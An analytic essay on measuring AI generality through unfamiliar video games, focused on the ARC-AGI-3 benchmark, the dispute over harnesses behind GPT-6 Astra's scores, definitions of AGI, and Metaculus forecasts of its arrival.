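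The pauses gave the models an advantage, since they often needed 20 minutes or more to play two minutes of a game. Their inability to react within a second explains little of the gap with human players, because they did about as badly on games that needed little quick movement. They were weakest at memory, planning and working out how an unfamiliar game behaves. They came close to human scores only on games that depended heavily on a single ability.

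Ying and colleagues limit prior exposure by keeping 90 of the 100 games private and adding new games and variants over time. No model can have memorised the code or levels of a private game. But the games are copies, and a model's training data may have covered the originals, which each had at least 10,000 reviews and which people judged very similar to the copies in their mechanics. The human players may have known the originals too.

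Two minutes is enough to see whether a player grasps the basic idea of a game, but not whether a model that starts badly would catch up after an hour, or whether it could follow a story and carry out a plan that takes several hours. The selection process had already removed most games that require such long play, and Ying and colleagues plan to add longer ones.

### The test that Togelius and his colleagues propose

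Togelius and his colleagues propose a much more demanding test in their 2026 position paper, which is to win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store. The test allows as much learning time as a human would need, which NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* puts at perhaps tens of hours per game. According to Popular Science, the paper says that researchers are "not even seriously attempting" this and that an LLM will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen.

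Their pessimism rests partly on weaknesses familiar from Atari and Go. Reinforcement learning needs practice, and search needs a simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models have learned mainly from text and have no good way to build up skill over long play. The paper attributes much of the success they do have to harnesses made for the particular game.

*Language and Thought* (2025) proposes nearly the same test on philosophical grounds. It argues that only AI systems built on language have shown strong general reasoning, and that this claim would be refuted if a system without language could learn to play almost any video game as well as humans do, with a similar amount of practice. The completed Pokémon runs don't test the claim, because the models that played were trained on language.

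The top-100 test has its own problems. People write most about popular games, so web training data will include guides to most of the list. A rule against training on the games would have to cover this text, or the organisers would have to choose games released after the model's training ended. "Winning" also has no clear meaning in an open-ended game such as Red Dead Redemption, which Popular Science uses as an example.

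The comparison with humans is also uneven, even when people and models get equal playing time. People bring years of experience handling objects to a new game, and designers test and revise games until human players stop getting stuck. Togelius and his colleagues acknowledge that good games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities". Ying and colleagues want to measure human-like intelligence, so they see this as a reason to use games, but it makes games less suitable for measuring intelligence in general.

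### Coding as a well-behaved game

Language models are skilled at programming even though they struggle with unfamiliar video games. In Smith's *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*, Togelius explains that coding is a "well-behaved game" because it has clear rules and goals, and failed tests reveal errors immediately. Models have also trained on enormous amounts of code. In Karpathy's terms, coding has clear evaluation, easy trial and error and a large human dataset, so success at it may not carry over to tasks that lack these features.

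This argument fits tasks with good automatic tests better than it fits software work as a whole, where people often disagree about what a program should do. Coding and games are also less separate than the argument suggests, because an agent can use its coding skill on any part of an unfamiliar game that it can turn into a programming problem. Gemini wrote its own path-finding programs during the Pokémon runs. In Karten and colleagues' later experiments, the best routes from such programs were soon within 10% of the shortest possible length.

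### Results from newer models

One reply to Togelius is that such verdicts quickly go out of date. Claude 3.7 reached only the third gym even with data from the game's memory, but within a year and a half models were finishing FireRed from screenshots. According to NYU Tandon's summary, performance drops sharply without custom tools. That was true of the 2025 models but doesn't fit the FireRed runs well. The seven models tested in AI GameStore are also no longer the strongest available, so its 8.5 result reflects models from the start of 2026.

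Most of this progress concerns a familiar game. The better evidence about unfamiliar games comes from Slay the Spire 2, a card-based strategy game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. OpenAI reports that the model beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges by operating a computer through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This contradicts the prediction of almost certain failure. However, OpenAI reports only one success and doesn't state the number of attempts, and the game is a sequel to a well-documented original that the model had also beaten. OpenAI adds that low scores can come from the harness, since letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarising old history roughly tripled its score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

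Evidence on whether models improve with practice is less favourable. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) asks agents to finish games as fast as possible and compares their times with human world records. In some runs the agent starts with a working solution, and several models never improved on it in Super Mario Land or the racing game SuperTuxKart. In a Civilization task, no model reduced its time over 100 turns, but the agents could not check their scores as they worked, which would make practice difficult for a person too.

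## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: two scores for one model

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another on the same private games. The games are from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how efficiently a system learns to play a game it has never seen. ARC Prize, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet, runs the benchmark and published both scores on the day OpenAI launched the model. Astra got the higher score with a harness that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

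ARC-AGI-3 avoids the main difficulty with Pokémon, because nobody has published walkthroughs of its private games. Unlike Go and Atari, it also gives the player neither the rules nor a chance to practise beforehand.

### Games without instructions

Chollet's original ARC puzzles gave the solver a few worked examples, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to gather the evidence by acting. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits until the player acts. No text explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

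The designers tried to keep outside knowledge from helping players by leaving out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, or that some pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs. They also ran up to a million random moves to confirm that players could not solve any level after the easy first one by luck.

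The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The semi-private games pass through the AI companies' servers during a test, so ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep the data.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered including it only if at least two of them finished every level. Humans can therefore solve 100% of the games, as ARC Prize says, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published records of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

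### How the score counts actions

A player who tries everything will eventually stumble on many solutions. In a preview competition in 2025, the two best entries worked roughly like this, exploring as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination. ARC Prize therefore scores how few actions a system needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each level,

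S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. The baseline is the upper median among the people who completed that level, so those who gave up do not affect it.

Suppose five people finish a level, in 14, 18, 20, 26 and 41 actions. The baseline is 20. A model that takes 25 actions scores (20 / 25)² = 64%, and one that takes 40 actions scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, here 100 actions, when finishing would earn only 4%.

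Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a model matches the baseline on the first level, scores 64% on the second and 25% on the third, and never finishes the fourth, its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 20.2%.

The benchmark score is the average over all games. Because of the squaring, a model can score low either by finishing few levels or by finishing many slowly.

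The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's text gives a maximum level score of 115%, but its equation applies the limit before squaring, which allows up to 132%.) A model also cannot score more for a game than the weighted share of levels it completed. It can still make up for a slow level with a fast one, so it can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level.

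Only actions in the game count toward an ARC-AGI-3 score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can compute for any length of time between moves without losing points. The benchmark therefore measures how much experience of a game a system needs, which is the main quantity in Chollet's definition of intelligence, but not how much computing it uses.

### From 0.50% to 62.7% on the standard harness

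For its official scores, ARC Prize originally gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. A harness written for particular games can raise a model's score without making the model more general. For example, researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

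The table shows successive best scores on the semi-private games with the standard harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March release, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both below the best score at release. Most of the rise in scores then came within about two months.

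The test conditions changed slightly between models. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation rewrote the prompt in June to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward, and because of the cost it did not retest the six earlier models. Some of the first small gains may therefore come from the prompt. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test that model only at "high" reasoning effort, while Astra scored 62.7% at "max", so the gap between those two models is somewhat uncertain. Neither difference could account for a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

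### What each harness lets a model keep

A reasoning model produces a long private train of thought before each reply. In July OpenAI said that the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 frames.

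A model can work around this by writing good notes. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms and the other numbers are lengths. In another it noted the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

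The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer supplies. It keeps the hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When a conversation becomes too long, it compacts the history instead of deleting the oldest part. Astra no longer has to decide after every move what to write down, or work out the game again from its notes.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on both harnesses.

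| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

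Reasoning effort greatly affected the score with the standard harness but hardly affected it with the Provider Adapter, where scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. These differences may be mostly chance, since ARC Prize normally runs each setting once.

The last row is the most puzzling because the Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 60 points at an effort of "none", where there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for much of that gain, or the setting may not switch reasoning off completely. ARC Prize's table doesn't show which explanation is right because it has no runs with only one of the two features turned on.

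### Costs and action counts

The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the better scores, was also more efficient. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort on both harnesses. On these, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

Astra still cost far more than a person. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, and the 62.7% run about $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. But in the max-effort run with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. According to R&D World, the 96% refers to the levels Astra completed, which must have been nearly all of them given its score of 98.6%.

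ARC Prize found that once the strongest models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

The comparison with people is imperfect because some conditions favoured the model and others favoured the people. The testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves, so some of them may have made more moves than they needed to. They also had to finish within 30 minutes. But they saw the grid as a coloured picture, while the model received it as text.

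*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception determines results on the benchmark more than planning does. ARC Prize thinks reading the frames is not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 could solve a game in the same text format once it had the Duke harness. That argument is not conclusive, since the harness let the model process its observations with code, which may have helped it perceive the grid as well as plan.

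### The dispute over the model's memory

OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its engineers ran that model on the public games with the official harness and then with their own, which retained reasoning and compacted the history. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI argued that its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, preserve that reasoning. A test that deletes it after every move therefore measures the model under conditions that few users encounter. OpenAI also noted that low public scores had misled it before, when benchmark operators used a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

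According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardised approach, without any provider's special settings, to keep the comparison fair. It also wants to prevent developers from improving their scores by engineering the harness, and it believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

OpenAI has the stronger case on comparisons with people. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use the same procedure for all test-takers, human or AI, and its human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize has the stronger case on comparisons between models, because companies offer different memory features and outsiders can't see what a hidden state contains.

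But a shared harness can still affect models unequally. Deleting hidden reasoning does more harm to a model that keeps its plans there than to one that writes them in its visible replies. The Decoder reports that the dispute in July was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked some features.

ARC Prize now reports and labels results from both harnesses, but still excludes custom harnesses from its official scores. According to the technology blog Noqta, Chollet rules out any harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use. The Provider Adapter meets this condition, so allowing it is a much smaller concession than allowing something like the Duke harness would have been.

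Older models had already reached the top of the scale with custom harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho with 100% on the public games on 29 July, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can have a separate builder program write an executable model of the game and test it against what has happened so far. ARC Prize may not have checked that score, and developers can study the public games as long as they like. Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of generality because it came from private games and a harness that wasn't designed for those games.

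### The like-for-like comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI claimed in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Press reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. The comparison is misleading because Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter, so the 92-point difference reflects both a better model and a better memory.

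The directly comparable scores are 7.8% and 62.7%. Both come from using the standard harness on the semi-private games, so the 55-point difference is mostly due to the model.

Comparing both models on the more generous harness would be equally fair, but ARC Prize has not published a semi-private score for Sol on it. The Hacker News commenter intenex quotes a note in which OpenAI estimates that Sol would score around 30%. If that is right, the models differ by about 70 points. The estimate comes from the company selling both models, though it is lower than the 38.3% OpenAI measured for Sol on the public games.

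Comparing scores across the public and semi-private sets is risky because it is unclear which set is harder. The April version of the benchmark's paper describes the public games as easier, while the November version of ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the official harness, which fits the April description.

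### Results since September

ARC Prize's *Results* lists several later models, most of them with scores close to the maximum:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

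The list doesn't name the harness for each score. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result on the Provider Adapter, so the other high scores may also come from that harness. They should not be added to the standard-harness series that ends at 62.7%.

Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored close to the maximum within eleven weeks, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate these companies' best models unless researchers use the harder harness. It still separates them from many other models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles and 81.7% on their harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model can be good at inferring a rule from given examples without being good at exploring a game to find the rule.

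### Karpathy's seven properties in ARC-AGI-3

Go had all seven of the properties that Karpathy listed as making AlphaGo's task convenient. ARC-AGI-3 has only some of them.

| Property | In ARC-AGI-3 | Does it hold during the test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic | The designers replay recorded games to check that they end the same way | Yes |
| 2. Fully observed | The player sees the whole grid, but a game can also have a hidden state | Mostly |
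| 3. Discrete actions | Up to five keys, undo, and a click on one of 4,096 cells | Yes |
| 4. Perfect simulator | The designers' game engine is one, but the player cannot consult it | No |
| 5. Short games | In the game vc33, a level takes people from under 5 to about 50 actions | Yes |
| 6. Clear evaluation, cheap trial and error | Completing a level is unmistakable, but every extra action lowers the score | Half |
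| 7. Large human datasets | None for the private games | No |

Karpathy graded the simulator and easy trial and error as critical. ARC-AGI-3 withholds the simulator and penalizes trial and error, which distinguishes Astra's result from most earlier landmarks. MuZero planned without being given the rules of its games, but only after playing millions of games. AdA learned new tasks in a few attempts, but its training tasks came from the same generator as most of its tests. Astra played each private game for the first time, without being told the rules or the goal, and usually needed fewer actions than the median tester who finished.

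A system that understands a game can build a simulator for itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. A further program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The model and its tools produced this result together, and ARC Prize's human testers had no such tools. But the result shows how a system can recover property 4 after enough exploration, provided the rules are simple and exact enough to write down.

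Properties 1, 3 and 5 make that much easier. In a deterministic game, a player can learn what a key does from one observation. The actions are few and discrete, so a player can try most of them. The game also pauses while the player thinks, which Karpathy's list doesn't mention. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have none of these advantages.

### Whether the games were as new to Astra as to people

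The table describes the conditions during the test, but a developer could restore the missing properties during training. It could generate thousands of similar games, let a model play them with no limit on actions, and reward it for exploring well. Each private game would still be new to the model, but the model would have practiced that kind of game extensively.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two ARC benchmarks, whether by accident or by design. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's colour names for the numbers in its grids, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. To make this harder in ARC-AGI-3, the designers built the private games so that their rules overlap little with those of the public games.

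Some evidence suggests that Claude Opus 5 was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, and The Decoder reports that it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a more unusual way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games, though his test could not show what Anthropic had used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results did not rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

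Witness is one person's benchmark, and this evidence concerns a different company's model. Still, it suggests that testing Astra on unfamiliar interactive tasks that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3 would help. If Astra's advantage came mainly from practice with the genre, that advantage should shrink on those tasks.

### Why ARC Prize praised Astra but did not call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what the strongest models can do and said it represented meaningful progress towards generalisation. ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Knoop, its other co-founder, said the evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking.

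These judgements are consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, a system that learns simple games much less efficiently than people is not AGI. But learning them efficiently is only one of the many things AGI would have to do, and ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Its post on Astra gives as reasons the benchmark's narrow scope and format, and its games' deterministic mechanics and fixed goals. These are largely the remaining conveniences in Karpathy's list.

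ARC Prize published the limits of its test before any model passed it, and it acknowledged that Astra had matched and surpassed people in action efficiency, which the test was built to measure. Both facts count against a possible objection that the foundation is moving the target, as critics of AI have often done. The foundation does describe the gap between AI and people as a moving target, and it plans further benchmarks, possibly on open-ended innovation and on AI systems that improve themselves.

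Others drew stronger conclusions from the 99.9% score. TNW reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on it. The commenter intenex thought that a model and harness that nearly complete the benchmark together must in effect be AGI. TNW objected that the score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI was selling a model. But any developer can use the memory features in the Provider Adapter, which weakens that objection.

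Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford criticised what they call benchmaxxing, in which a company reruns evaluations under different conditions until its score improves. The draft post that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at max effort, 98.6%, while the published post gave its slightly higher score at high effort. On this benchmark, the choice of effort level mattered far less than the choice of harness, since all six Provider Adapter scores were above 96%.

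Astra's results on other tests are more relevant to generality. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. That was the same score as the model it replaced and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Astra made up facts less often than its predecessor and did better on long pieces of knowledge work, but it did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The declines on particular tests are harder to dismiss, because a general improvement in learning new tasks should help with most of them, or at least do no harm.

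## How breadth enters definitions of general AI and forecasts of its arrival

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). ARC Prize had just tested Astra and declined to call it AGI. This disagreement is partly about what the term means. Researchers agree that a general AI must handle many kinds of task, but not on how many, how well, or whether it must also learn tasks its developers never trained it for.

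### Performance and generality as separate axes

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, examined nine earlier definitions for Google DeepMind. All nine included generality to some degree, but some left out how well a system must perform. The team therefore rates systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard. Performance has five levels:

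- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile
- **Exceptional:** at least the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

From the Competent level upwards, a system is compared with adults who have the skill, so one that writes English is compared only with fluent, literate people. To earn a level as a general system, it must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. It does not have to perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills, because developers cannot prepare a system for every use in advance.

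Under this scheme, AlphaZero is "Superhuman Narrow AI". The chatbots of 2023 are "Emerging AGI", which is four levels lower in performance but classed as general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that such chatbots were already AGI because they could do so many different things. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but reply that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet perform well enough.

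The generality axis is the less developed one, with only two positions. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, and whether any are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since no person is good at everything either. They want testers to keep adding tasks. This makes it much easier to show that a system falls short than that it qualifies, because testers can show a shortfall by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot.

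Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match. It argues that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or reliably compare AI systems with people.

### Five levels of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality more finely to help regulators judge how widely a system's effects may spread. A specialised agent can do harm in its own field, while a general one may carry risks from one sector to another. They define five levels above G.0, which means no ability at any task.

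| Level | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, such as one game, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
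| G.5 | All of them | None |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not include AlphaZero among their examples, and its rating depends on whether one counts the learning procedure or the trained network as the agent. The learning procedure mastered chess, shogi and Go, which fits G.2 almost word for word. Each trained network plays one game and transfers nothing to the others, which fits G.1. G.1 seems the better rating for their purpose, because a regulator has to deal with the deployed system.

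The levels also depend on how finely one divides tasks. Waymo's car gets G.2 because driving involves several jobs, such as navigating and avoiding obstacles, but one could divide Go the same way, into opening play, fighting and counting territory.

### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its tests on a theory from human psychology, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, instead of on tasks picked by the researchers. Psychologists derived this theory from over a century of studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. The paper adapts tests of ten broad abilities from the theory, with each ability worth 10 points out of 100.

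| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The equal weights are meant to prioritize breadth, but adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. It earns nine points from the two, yet he doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the average with a measure of how coherent the abilities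 are.

GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on the choice of average. If each ability is a percentage, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 0% because one of the ten scores is zero. Counting that zero as 1%, as Ying and colleagues did for their video games, raises the geometric mean to about 39%.

A second difficulty is that psychologists designed the tests for people, and a developer can train a model on that kind of test. Chollet found the same problem in chess. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the risk by specifying abilities and sample tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can write new questions. Only a few of the abilities, mainly on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, directly concern learning something new. The rest of the profile measures how much a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it.

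### Where the verdicts differ

The table compares AlphaZero with language models on all three scales. The last two ratings of AlphaZero follow from the definitions and are not the researchers' own.

| Scale | AlphaZero | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman Narrow AI | Emerging AGI (chatbots of 2023) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.1 for each network, G.2 for the method | G.3 (ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
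| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 0% | 57% (GPT-5) |

All three scales rank the language models as more general, but they differ in how much credit they give AlphaZero for its strength. Morris and colleagues give it their highest grade for performance. On the ten-ability profile it scores zero because it cannot read a question or recall a story, and a chess program that lost to beginners would get the same score.

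Astra should rate at least as high as these older models, but how much higher is debatable. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but ARC-AGI-3 tests only one kind of learning. On the ten-ability profile, memory is the hardest ability to rate. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning, and a tester would have to decide whether such memory belongs to the model. Reynolds takes a strict view, writing that current models use long contexts and outside retrieval to "fake persistence".

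### Separate training and broad training

These scales mostly describe what a finished system can do. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways of training a system to do it. Developers can train a system separately for each task, as they did for Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Ngo compared this to electricity, a general technology that engineers still have to adapt to each use. Developers can also train a system broadly, so that it picks up new tasks with little or no further data. The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed early signs of this, since they could attempt tasks they had not been specifically trained for. Ngo expected separate training to achieve a lot where data are plentiful, but he doubted that it would work for a job like running a company, because nobody can supply enough examples.

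The value of a narrow landmark depends heavily on which of the two routes leads to general AI. If developers get there by training for each task in turn, every landmark completes one of the tasks and suggests that others with the same simplifications may come next. AlphaZero's single procedure for three games would then be a major step.

If researchers reach general AI by training systems on a broad range of tasks, AlphaZero's victories are weak evidence of progress toward it, because the winning networks could not handle tasks outside their training. A mediocre result on held-out tasks would be more informative. AdA, which learned to solve small puzzles in a few attempts, would deserve more attention than a new champion Go program.

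Language models have come mainly by the broad route and rate as the most general systems on all three scales, which supports Ngo's expectation. But developers now mix broad training with practice on particular tasks. SIMA 2's underlying model needed training on recordings of people playing before it could handle games, and developers train language models heavily on code. So when such a model reaches a landmark, researchers have to find out how much targeted training it had first.

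### The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

In January 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question that has breadth in its conditions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). One system has to pass four very different tests:

- It must converse well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test.
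- It must get at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to.
- It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission exam. It works from images of the pages and may have had fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
- It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

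The system must also be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam problem or report on its progress in the game. Four specialist programs in one package would not qualify. The limit of a hundred hours of play is also strict. It equals about 21.6 million frames, while Agent57's published Atari scores came after 90 billion, over 4,000 times as many.

The table gives the median forecast, the date by which the combined forecast puts the chance at 50%.

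| When | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | About 2032 |
| Around the turn of 2022 | About 2042 |
| Spring 2022, before Gato | About 2036 |
| 31 October 2022 | About 2028 |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 |
| June 2025 | 3 February 2027 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |

#### The fall in 2022

DeepMind announced Gato, a single network for hundreds of tasks, in May 2022, and by the end of October the median forecast was about eight years earlier than in the spring. At least one forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026 because of Gato. This person had doubted that anyone would try to combine language and game playing in one system, in which case the question's conditions might go unmet long after they were achievable. Gato combined the two. The new forecast is a reasonable response to the question as worded, but it reflects a changed view of what researchers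 would choose to build more than of how soon machines could have the abilities.

The timing does not prove that Gato caused the wider fall. The median had already dropped by about six years before Gato appeared. Other models also came out that spring: DeepMind's language model Chinchilla and its vision and language model Flamingo, Google's language model PaLM, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Two of the four tests are mainly about language, and PaLM was far better at language than Gato. The group of forecasters also changed during the earlier drop. About 60 people joined within a few days, increasing the group by roughly a fifth, so the median could have moved without anyone changing their forecast.

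A related question narrows the period a little. In Metaculus's *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first...* (2020), people predicted the arrival date for AGI that the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. The question closed on 26 April 2022, about two weeks before Gato. Its 81 participants predicted May 2035, but the answer was June 2030. Gato, or something else between late April and July, may have surprised people. Some of the 81 may also not have updated their forecasts after the news of early April.

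#### The move to later dates in 2025 and 2026

Between December 2024 and July 2026, the median forecast moved about 20 months later. In that time AI companies released much stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, so the shift is puzzling if one reads it as a judgment about AI progress.

The passage of time could explain most or all of the median's move to a later date. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the conditions would be met by 10 September 2025, and 50% by 11 December 2026. A straight line between those points gives about 42% by late July 2026. The question was still open then, which ruled out the outcomes covered by that 42%. The new median should therefore fall halfway through the remaining 58%, at the 71st percentile of the old forecast. The old 75th percentile was October 2029, so a straight line from the old median puts the new one at about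 spring 2029. The actual median was somewhat earlier, in August 2028. This rough calculation gives no sign that forecasters had become more pessimistic about the technology.

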